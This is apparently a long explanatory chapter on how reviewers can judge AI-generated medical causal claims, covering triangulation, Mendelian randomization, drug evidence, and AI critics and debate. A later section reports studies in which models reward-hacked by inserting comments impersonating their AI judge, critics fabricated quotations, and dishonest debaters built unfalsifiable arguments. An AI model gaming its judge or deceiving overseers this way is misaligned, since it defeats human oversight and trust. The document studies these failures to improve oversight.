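Now suppose the other result comes from a different statistical method applied to the same records. If the original analysis was positive even though the claim is false, something such as unrecorded frailty probably biased it, and will bias the new method too. The new result might then be positive 90% of the time if the claim is false and 95% of the time if it is true. The ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, which raises the total from 5 to 5.3. For this reason, Lawlor and colleagues don't count several ways of adjusting one dataset as triangulation.

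Another database helps more, but not much if doctors there also avoid giving drug D to frail patients. A database where the bias runs in the opposite direction would be better. In a country whose guidelines reserve drug D for patients at high risk of stroke, confounding should make the drug look harmful, so it would be an unlikely explanation for a lower rate of dementia among the drug's users.

How researchers detect the disease also matters. *Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) examines whether alcohol affects dementia. Surveys that test everyone's memory on a schedule catch dementia that medical records miss in people who don't see a doctor, but they lose people who die or drop out between tests. For drug D, a few thousand people with scheduled memory tests could be more useful than another million records.

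Approaches can also disagree because they measure different things. Lawlor and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence on whether lower blood pressure prevents coronary heart disease. All three showed a benefit, which was largest in genetic studies and smallest in trials. The likely biases would have exaggerated the benefit in the trials and cohort studies, so they don't explain this order. Duration might explain it, since people had lower blood pressure for about 5 years in the trials, 13 in the cohorts and 55 in the genetic studies. This explanation is sensible, but researchers can nearly always find one once they have seen the results, so an agent should write down the expected biases and durations before it compares the estimates.

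### Genes as a stand-in for random assignment

Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene by chance. If a genetic variant slightly lowers blood pressure, some children inherit it and others don't, whatever their doctors later prescribe. Mendelian randomization uses this natural lottery to estimate the effect of blood pressure on disease. De Ruiter, Tschiderer and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomisation*, list three assumptions:

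- Relevance: the variant is strongly associated with the exposure, here blood pressure.
- Independence: the variant and the disease have no common cause. Ancestry can be one, if a group has both a higher frequency of the variant and a higher rate of the disease for other reasons.
- Exclusion: the variant affects the disease only through the exposure.

The estimate is the variant's effect on the disease divided by its effect on the exposure. Suppose a variant in the gene for drug D's target lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg and the log odds of dementia by 0.020. The ratio is 0.020 per mmHg. If drug D lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the predicted change in the log odds is −0.20, an odds ratio of 0.82.

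The exclusion assumption fails if the variant also affects dementia by another route, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. If 0.015 of the 0.020 comes from an effect on cholesterol in the brain, only 0.005 comes from blood pressure, and the correct odds ratio for a 10 mmHg reduction is 0.95. The calculation scales up the variant's whole effect on dementia, so even a small effect by another route can cause a large error.

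The method also needs very large samples. Reliably detecting a change of 0.020 would take about 80,000 people with dementia and 80,000 without, even for a variant carried by half of all gene copies.

Researchers usually combine many variants, hoping that their side effects differ. Some methods still work if a minority of the variants are invalid, and another, MR-Egger, allows for side effects that push the estimate in one direction on average. But de Ruiter and colleagues say it is generally impossible to rule out horizontal pleiotropy completely.

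Despite these problems, the method has answered questions that ordinary cohort studies couldn't. People with more C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, have more coronary heart disease. Genetic variants that raise the protein don't appear to raise the risk, so the protein is probably a sign of the disease process rather than a cause.

For drug D, genetic evidence is useful mainly because its biases differ from those in the health records. People whose genes lower their blood pressure may also live longer, including some who are frail for other reasons and go on to develop dementia. That would tend to hide a benefit of the drug, whereas the prescribing habits in the health records probably exaggerate one.

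Suppose a genetic study has a 60% chance of showing a protective effect if drug D works and a 12% chance if it doesn't. Of that 12%, 5 percentage points come from chance and most of the rest from pleiotropy. A positive result has an evidence ratio of 5, so it raises the odds that the claim is true from about 1:55 to about 1:11, or from a probability of about 2% to 8%. It would still be weak evidence about starting the drug at 70, because the variant acts from birth, and the study would miss any effect of the drug on other targets.

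### An agent that runs the whole analysis

Researchers publish genetic study results for millions of variants, and free software does the calculations, which helps explain why so many formulaic papers have appeared recently. In *MR-MAS*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system of six language-model agents that automates the entire process. The user names an exposure and a disease, and the agents plan the study, find genetic data in a public catalogue, choose variants, write and run the code, interpret the results, then draft and review a paper. A full run took 49 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

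Wei and colleagues tested MR-MAS on 28 pairs of exposures and diseases, using five estimation methods for each. Of the six pairs they considered causal, five had a p-value below 0.05 with the standard method. No method detected the sixth, LDL cholesterol and stroke. None of the ten pairs they considered implausible or non-causal had a p-value below 0.05 with any method. That is encouraging, but zero errors in ten pairs is compatible with an error rate as high as 31%.

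A comparison with an older system, MRAgent, makes MR-MAS's clean record less reassuring. MRAgent reported three positive effects on the same ten pairs. When Wei and colleagues gave MR-MAS the data MRAgent had used for those three, MR-MAS also reported two of them. Its better record therefore depended partly on which data it chose and how it prepared them, so a reviewer should ask for the result with other suitable datasets.

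MR-MAS also gave very similar estimates when Wei and colleagues repeated the workflow ten times with each of four language models, even though the code differed from run to run. This shows that the system is stable, but a pleiotropic variant would produce the same wrong estimate in every run.

MR-MAS can check relevance, because the data show how strongly each variant predicts the exposure, but it can't verify independence or exclusion. Its pleiotropy tests detect only some patterns, and five methods applied to the same variants are not five independent pieces of evidence. Wei and colleagues accept that the system can't eliminate the biases of Mendelian randomization and want experts to review its output.

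### How much genetic support has helped drugs

We can compare the assumed ratio of 5 with the record of real drugs. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases against published genetic findings. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of human trials to the market as those without it. The ratio was highest, at 3.7, when the support came from rare inherited diseases, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible.

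Only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. If genetic support raises that to 26%, the odds of success roughly triple. Approval also depends on safety and money, so this isn't quite the evidence ratio for a causal claim, but it suggests that a ratio of 5 is somewhat high for an ordinary genetic finding.

The 2.6 estimate has held up in part. In October 2026, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues reproduced it almost exactly in *ct-validation* using the original trial data, but their estimates from other trial databases ranged from 1.52 to 2.92. The lowest came from a broad collection of public records in which 36% of programmes counted as successes, compared with 14% in the original data. Even perfect evidence could raise a 36% success rate only to 100%, which is less than a threefold improvement.

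Most of the genetic evidence in the 2024 analysis appeared after the drug programmes had begun, so the figure doesn't directly show what happens when a company picks targets by genetics. An earlier study by King, Davis and Degner (2019), *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from rare inherited diseases did predict later successes.

Minikel and colleagues also ignored the direction of the genetic effect, so they counted a target as supported even if the genetics implied that the drug would make the disease worse. The claim about drug D depends entirely on that direction, so a reviewer shouldn't accept "genetically supported" without it. Genetic links can also be warnings. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that a side effect was twice as likely when genetic evidence linked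 the drug's target to a similar trait.

### When the designs disagree: paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is the usual painkiller in pregnancy. Many observational studies have linked it to autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the children. Women take it for fever, infection and pain, and some carry genes that raise their children's risk, so confounding is an obvious worry.

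In Sweden, Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) followed 2,480,797 children born between 1995 and 2019. By age ten, 1.53% of those exposed to paracetamol before birth had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of unexposed children. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.05 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. This controls for anything the siblings share, such as their parents' education and much of their inherited risk. The hazard ratio fell to 0.98 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

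*Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders* (Prada, Ritz and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. It reviewed 46 studies, of which 27 reported a harmful association, 9 found none and 4 suggested a protective effect. It too appeals to triangulation, because cohort studies, studies that measure the drug in blood or other samples, and animal experiments have different weaknesses. The review discloses that co-author Andrea Baccarelli had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in litigation over the drug.

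Most of the 27 positive studies could share the same confounding, so they are not 27 independent pieces of evidence. A meta-analysis by Oliveira and colleagues, *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (2026), describes a study in which mothers with a higher genetic risk of ADHD were more likely to take paracetamol late in pregnancy, with the odds rising 11% for each standard deviation of genetic risk. Measuring the drug in blood avoids errors in mothers' recall but doesn't remove confounding by inherited risk. Animal experiments avoid that confounding but can't show that ordinary human doses cause autism.

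Prada and colleagues have a good objection to the Swedish study, though. Midwives recorded paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, while other Swedish studies from the same period found 56% to 63%. The study may therefore have counted more than five in six users as unexposed. Comparing siblings makes this error worse, because a mother who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy will often take it in the next.

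As a rough calculation, suppose paracetamol raises the risk of autism by 10%, and half of the supposedly unexposed children were exposed. The full comparison would show about 1.10 ÷ 1.05 = 1.05, which is what the Swedish researchers found. If 80% of the supposedly unexposed siblings were exposed, the sibling comparison would show 1.10 ÷ 1.08 = 1.02, well within the Swedish interval. The same results could therefore come from a harmless drug with some confounding or from a slightly harmful drug with poor records. Poor records are much less likely to hide a doubling of the risk, since even with 80% exposed, the sibling comparison would show 2.00 ÷ 1.80 = 1.11, which is outside the interval.

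Critics of sibling designs also point out that siblings share some of the biological steps by which a drug might act, so comparing them may remove part of a real effect. In reply, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, an appraisal from May 2026, says that the sibling analysis still included more than 31,000 participants and that midwives recorded drug use before anyone knew which children would be diagnosed. Both points are fair, but neither corrects for the missing users.

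This evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Another ordinary cohort study would add little. A sibling study that measured paracetamol in stored blood would address both inherited risk and poor records.

### Effects in cells and on surrogate outcomes

Laboratory experiments are a third source of evidence. They can show a real effect in cells without showing that patients benefit, as in the tests of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and Robin's eye drug.

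The value of such a result depends on how often useless drugs pass the same test. If 90% of drugs that help patients pass it, and 45% of those that don't help also pass, then passing has an evidence ratio of only 2. Researchers can estimate the 45% only by running the test on drugs that have already failed in patients, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone has done this.

The early record of drugs from AI companies fits this concern. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether the drug works. The phase 2 rate is close to the historical average. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should act on.

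Evidence from patients can have the same gap when a trial measures a surrogate outcome, an easily observed substitute for what patients care about. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular beats die more often than other survivors, and in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, so the surrogate had improved in everyone. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

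The drugs suppressed irregular beats, which did predict death, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, a separate route from treatment to outcome. Pleiotropy causes the same failure in genetic studies. A surrogate is reliable only if the drug has no other important effect on the outcome, and a trial that measures only the surrogate can't test that. If the agent reported that drug D reduced amyloid in the brain, the reviewer would still need evidence that people on the drug kept their memories for longer.

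### When evidence gathered by AI is independent

Suppose an agent reports that a genetic study, a cell experiment and 30 papers all support drug D. To count the independent pieces of evidence, the reviewer has to trace each one back to the people studied, the measurements and the analysis. The 30 papers may describe the same cohort or cite one another. The count can also depend on the software that produces it. *Democritus*, a paper on using language models to extract causal claims from text, reports that how paraphrases are handled changes which claims accumulate support.

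Errors spread through a shared literature as well. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a narrative review from April 2026, says that 1.42% of the exposed Swedish children had autism, but the Swedish study reported 1.53%. Adding the adjusted difference of 0.09 percentage points to the unadjusted rate in unexposed children gives the lower figure. The meta-analysis by Oliveira and colleagues reported an 18% increase in the odds of autism. *Comments on: Prenatal acetaminophen and autism*, a letter by Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026), attributes that increase to a single estimate that Oliveira and colleagues had extracted incorrectly. An agent that reads ten later papers repeating the 1.42% or the 18% has still found only one source for that figure.

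Asking another language model to check the work helps less than it seems, because most models learn from much of the same text. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false claims will pass both. If the second model accepts 60% of the false claims that the first accepted, 12% will pass both.

Supporting evidence is also weaker when the agent picks it from many analyses. Suppose the agent ran ten separate genetic analyses for drug D and reported only the best. With a 12% chance of a false positive each time, at least one would come out positive 72% of the time even if the drug did nothing. The evidence ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.4, and the claim's chance of being true would rise to only 2.5%, not 8%. The reviewer therefore needs a complete log of the analyses run to find supporting evidence, just as for the original finding.

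### Reaching a conclusion without a trial

Doctors now treat smoking as a proven cause of lung cancer, even though nobody could randomize people to smoke for thirty years. In a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped establish the link, offered nine viewpoints for judging such cases. He warned against treating them as rules that a claim must satisfy.

| Viewpoint | Smoking and lung cancer | Drug D and dementia |
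|---|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers' death rate nine to ten times that of non-smokers | Rate 20% lower, or 10% after calibration |
| Consistency | Many studies in several countries | One database |
| Specificity | Excess deaths especially marked for lung cancer | Unrelated outcomes also look less common |
| Time order | Smoking began decades before the cancer | Early dementia may affect prescribing |
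| Dose and response | Heavier smokers at higher risk | Not yet tested |
| Plausibility | Tobacco tar causes cancer in animals | High blood pressure damages small vessels in the brain |
| Coherence | Lung cancer rose after cigarette smoking did | Not yet tested |
| Experiment | Risk was lower in people who quit | No trial |
| Analogy | Other inhaled substances cause lung cancer | Other blood pressure drugs may offer a comparison |

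The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong because the studies had different weaknesses. In 1950 Hill and Richard Doll compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 other hospital patients. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Patients might have misremembered or exaggerated their smoking, so Doll and Hill next asked about 40,000 British doctors about their habits and waited to see who died. Faulty memories couldn't explain that result, since an illness that began later couldn't have influenced the doctors' answers.

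The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smoking did nothing, a trait responsible for a ninefold risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. The confounding E-value for a ninefold risk is about 17.5, compared with 1.81 for drug D. A gene also wouldn't easily explain why people who quit did better than those who went on smoking. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of identical Nordic twins in which only one twin had smoked. The smokers had about five times the rate of lung cancer of their twins, who had the same genes. For paracetamol, by contrast, the association disappeared when researchers compared siblings.

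Most claims that reach a reviewer will involve small effects, like drug D's, rather than large ones like smoking's. Several modest biases can together produce a small effect, so agreement between studies is convincing only if their biases differ. A plausible mechanism deserves particularly little weight when an AI system proposed the claim, because a language model can write one for almost any drug and disease. It could also have explained the opposite result if drug D's users had developed more dementia.

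## Using AI critics and debates to help human reviewers

A language model that can write a mechanism for almost any claim can also write objections to the claim. These objections could help a reviewer with 65 claims, who doesn't have time to check the log, study design, controls and outside evidence for each one by hand.

An AI critic can help reviewers by reading the agent's work and listing its flaws. Decomposition splits a claim into questions small enough for a person to check. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Consultancy resembles the reviewer's usual situation, because an agent that submits a claim also writes the case for it.

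### Critics and smaller questions

A critic takes the fewest resources of these aids. For drug D, the reviewer could give a second model the full log and ask which errors are most likely to have changed the hazard ratio. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics in those studies also invented problems, which waste the reviewer's time and can lead them to reject a sound claim.

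Decomposition gives the reviewer more control. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. "Does drug D prevent dementia?" is too big to check, but a reviewer can use the log to check whether follow-up started at the first prescription, whether the comparison group took another blood pressure drug, and whether the agent ignored diagnoses in the first few years. POPPER similarly tests a hypothesis one implication at a time.

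It is hard to know which questions to ask. If a reviewer's checklist leaves out frailty, a badly confounded study can pass every item. Debate is supposed to fix this by giving a debater a reason to look for the missing question.

### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. For this to favour the truth, four things have to hold:

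1. A judge who can't evaluate a whole answer can still evaluate a narrow enough statement.
2. A single line of argument, picked out by two strong opponents, can stand in for all the others.
3. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
4. Training finds the strategies that win under these conditions, and keeps the two systems about equally strong.

A counting problem shows how a short debate could settle a long calculation. Suppose one system states that 8,400 of 1,048,576 patients have a dementia code in their records. It must also give the count for each half of the patients. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong too, and the opponent points out a wrong one. The first system then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After 20 rounds they disagree about one patient, so the judge has to check only 20 additions and that patient's record.

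Irving and colleagues make the same argument for prime numbers and then generalize it. A judge who sees only a proposed answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the same judge watched a debate between perfect debaters, the judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real judges get tired and debaters aren't perfect.

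The case for debate depends mostly on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that claim holds. In their own experiment, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. That is a big improvement, but the liar could only choose misleading pixels, not fake them, whereas a language model can misdescribe a study.

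### Errors that nobody can find

The counting debate works because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that people debating physics questions often can't locate the error. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, though neither knows where it is.

A dishonest debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim supports the answer. After the debater does this repeatedly, the argument rests on many plausible subclaims, some of them false. An honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

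Barnes and Christiano give the example of a 617-digit number that mathematicians know has factors. The dishonest debater says it has no factor below some chosen value and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but finding out which could require factoring the number.

A medical report can have this form without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent adjusts for 300 diagnosis codes but defines one of them wrongly. The critic may be sure that the estimate is biased without knowing which code is responsible. A reviewer who checks 30 codes at random has a 10% chance of finding the error.

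*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to handle arguments containing an error that neither system can locate. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither system can locate a mistake, the estimator wins. The prover therefore gains nothing from such an argument, because it can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable.

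Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

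The report with 300 codes fails this condition. If each definition independently has a 99% chance of being right, all 300 are right only 5% of the time. If each has a 99.9% chance, all 300 are right 74% of the time, and no reviewer can tell 99% from 99.9%. By contrast, an argument that needs any three of its five independent lines of evidence to hold succeeds 99.1% of the time if each line has a 90% chance of holding, and 98.9% of the time if each has an 89% chance. Triangulation is preferable to one elaborate analysis for the same reason, and the argument here depends just as heavily on the lines being independent.

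The protocol rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments behind them. That may be too strict for a reviewer who is choosing leads to follow up.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions and found that neither became reliably truthful. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training. That may be right, but their model had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is little evidence of what current models would do.

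### When people judge the debates

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the experiments closest to a reviewer's task. The researchers took 121 claims about COVID-19 whose truth or falsity experts had documented from journal articles, and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim true or false, questioned one or two AI systems that could cite sources over three rounds, and then judged the claim again.

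| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In 140 sessions, the person started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and in about half of these the person switched to the wrong one. This is a concern for anyone who reads only the submitting agent's case. People were also overconfident after consultancy. Their score for matching confidence to accuracy was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, where lower is better and always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

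The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy on ten scientific and technological developments that most people haven't heard of, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

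The 16-point gain is weaker evidence than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval for the final accuracy at about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The final gap between the groups, about nine points, could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0. Their best result came from combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

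Both experiments suggest, plausibly, that hearing an opponent protects people from a persuasive but wrong adviser. But after a debate, people were still wrong 30% to 42% of the time on questions with known answers.

### When a weaker AI system is the judge

Reviewers with 65 claims and more arriving could let an AI model judge the debates as well, but AI judges had mixed results in the study by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance. These models started far ahead of the human participants, so they had less to gain.

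Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle is correct. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of merely summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the same conditions are sensible for human reviewers, who gain little from copying a critic's objections into a report without testing them.

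They also found that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A reviewer short of time should start with a single critique.

Debate may matter more in training than in a single review. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model is rewarded when an AI judge approves its answer, so it can learn to get approval without doing the task well. This is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments.

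When the same model also learned to play a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more than the two-point gain because nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the right answers.

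But the critics also learned tricks. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words controlled this but also cut off explanations that might have helped. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because training rewarded it for attacking them. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default result in fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also mention a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

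A reviewer should expect a critic trained this way to object to everything, so the objections are useful only once the reviewer has checked which ones hold up.

### A debate about drug D

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers. Nobody knows the correct answer for drug D, so nobody can count how often debates about claims like this one end correctly. The debaters can't settle the question either, because nobody can observe what would have happened to drug D's users without the drug. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a coin toss, where debate is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

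Both debaters may also be wrong in the same way. Competition discourages lies that the opponent can spot, but it does nothing about shared errors, and two copies of one model will make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose the 70% accuracy from the COVID-19 experiment did carry over and was the same for true and false claims. A verdict in favour of drug D would then have an evidence ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, and would raise the claim's chance of being true from 2% to about 4.5%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a debate about the same records adds no new data.

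The best reply is that even without a verdict, a debate can help the reviewer find the assumption that decides the question and the easiest way to test it. Suppose the reviewer had held the debate after the agent repaired its design but before it ran any negative controls.

The system arguing for the claim points out that the analysis now compares people starting drug D with people starting another blood pressure drug, and still finds a hazard ratio of 0.80. Its opponent answers that doctors may avoid drug D in frail patients. The first system replies that the analysis adjusts for age, diabetes and past strokes. The opponent objects that the records contain no measure of frailty, and that a large enough difference in frailty between the two groups could produce the whole result. The first system says that nobody has shown such a difference.

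By now the two AI systems are arguing about one assumption, that the patient groups were equally healthy apart from what the records show. The reviewer asks each system to name a result that would count against its side. If drug D's users were healthier in general, they should also have fewer of the illnesses that the drug can't affect. The opponent predicts hazard ratios below 1 for those illnesses, and the defender predicts ratios of about 1. The reviewer stops the debate without naming a winner and asks for tests on fifty of these illnesses, called negative controls, which need no new patients. When the agent runs the tests, the evidence for the claim disappears.

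A system that gains only by winning has no reason to propose a test that might go against it, so the debate rules need to give it one. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For medical claims, the reviewer could also reward a debater that proposes a test both sides accept.

Even a good debate can settle on an incomplete test. For example, negative controls such as ingrown toenails can't show whether doctors avoid prescribing drug D to patients whose memory is failing. If neither AI system raises this problem, the reviewer won't hear about it. None of these experiments measured how often debates pick a good test, so for now only argument supports using debate this way.

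### How many errors reviewers catch

Human reviewers often miss major errors. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three research papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper, and training them made little difference.

AI reviewers' performance depends heavily on what they can see. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with correct records of AI agents that looked up laboratory results and ordered treatments in a simulated hospital system. She made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six AI models then judged both the faulty and the correct records.

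When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, they flagged 7% of the correct records. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, they then flagged faulty records 81 percentage points more often than correct ones. Also showing them the agent's written reasoning didn't help overall and made them worse at spotting misreported values. A critic for drug D should therefore get the code, the data and the output, and it may do better without the agent's explanation.

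Together, the AI judges and a rule-based program that read the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. That is impressive, but the program checked doses, patient identity and laboratory tests, which are largely what the planted errors affected. The benchmark's automatic grader passed all 38 records in which a laboratory check had been skipped.

Research data are harder for AI critics to check. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on real life-science datasets, some with planted defects and some clean. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of the evaluations that involved checking data and 34.2% of those that involved checking an analysis. They lost marks for rejecting sound data, and for noticing a limitation and then ignoring it in their conclusions. A reviewer should look for that second fault in the agent's report, which might mention possible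 confounding on page 9 but still say on page 1 that drug D prevents dementia.

AI judges rate ideas too generously. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had written from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. When AI models rated hypotheses on the same scales, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores had little effect. The models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own hypotheses.

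The scientists' ratings are opinions, and the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own work, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But a judge that gives nearly every claim a 6 or 7 out of 9 can't help a reviewer decide which of 65 claims to drop. The AI models were also less likely than people to propose that an expected effect is absent, though "no effect" is the right answer for most drug–disease pairs. In 90.6% of the cases where people had proposed this, none of the models did.

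### Testing a critic with known errors

A reviewer can test a critic before relying on it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to do this with matched cases, one sound and the other identical except for a single error. The pilot used only one chemistry exercise and five altered versions, but it shows which failures to look for. When Lavinda neutrally asked ChatGPT to evaluate the results, it identified three of the five errors. It found the other two only after she told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and in one of those cases it still got the corrected calculation wrong. It also raised speculative objections to the sound version.

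For claims like drug D's, the test could go as follows:

1. Collect reports whose analyses a statistician has checked line by line. The analysis has to be sound, but nobody needs to know whether the drug works.
2. Copy each report and plant one error in the copy. Update every number that depends on it, so that an inconsistency doesn't give the error away.
3. Give the critic each version in a fresh session, with the same neutral request and the same access to code and data that it will have in real reviews.
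4. Record whether it finds the error, whether it explains and repairs it correctly, and how often it objects to the sound version.
5. Report the results separately for each type of error, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

The planted errors should be ones that have misled people before:

| Error | Change to the sound report |
|---|---|
| Immortal time | Start follow-up when patients enter the records, not at the first prescription |
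| Long-term users | Delete the rule that excludes people already taking the drug |
| Hidden search | Report one analysis and leave nine others in the log |
| Misused source | Cite a study that found no effect as support |
| Overclaiming | Change "is associated with" to "prevents" in the conclusion |

A handful of test cases isn't enough to measure how often an AI critic misses errors. If a critic finds all 20 planted cases of immortal time bias, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. Counting false alarms matters as much as counting the errors found, because a critic could find every error by objecting to every report.

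An AI critic with good scores can still miss many flawed reports. Suppose it catches 80% of flawed reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that 75 of 100 submitted reports have a serious flaw, roughly the share that Hansford and colleagues found among observational drug studies. The critic flags 60 of the 75 flawed reports and two or three of the 25 sound ones. About 37 reports pass, and 15 of those are flawed, so a report that passes has about a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw. That is much lower than 75%, but still too high for reviewers to skip their own checks.

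### When several reviewers miss the same error

Adding more AI critics helps little if they all miss the same errors. If each of five critics misses 40% of errors independently, all five will miss the same error only about 1% of the time. But suppose that 30% of errors are of a kind that no current model notices, and each critic independently misses 14% of the rest. Each critic still misses about 40% overall, but adding a second lowers the share that goes unnoticed to about 31%, and adding three more lowers it only to about 30%.

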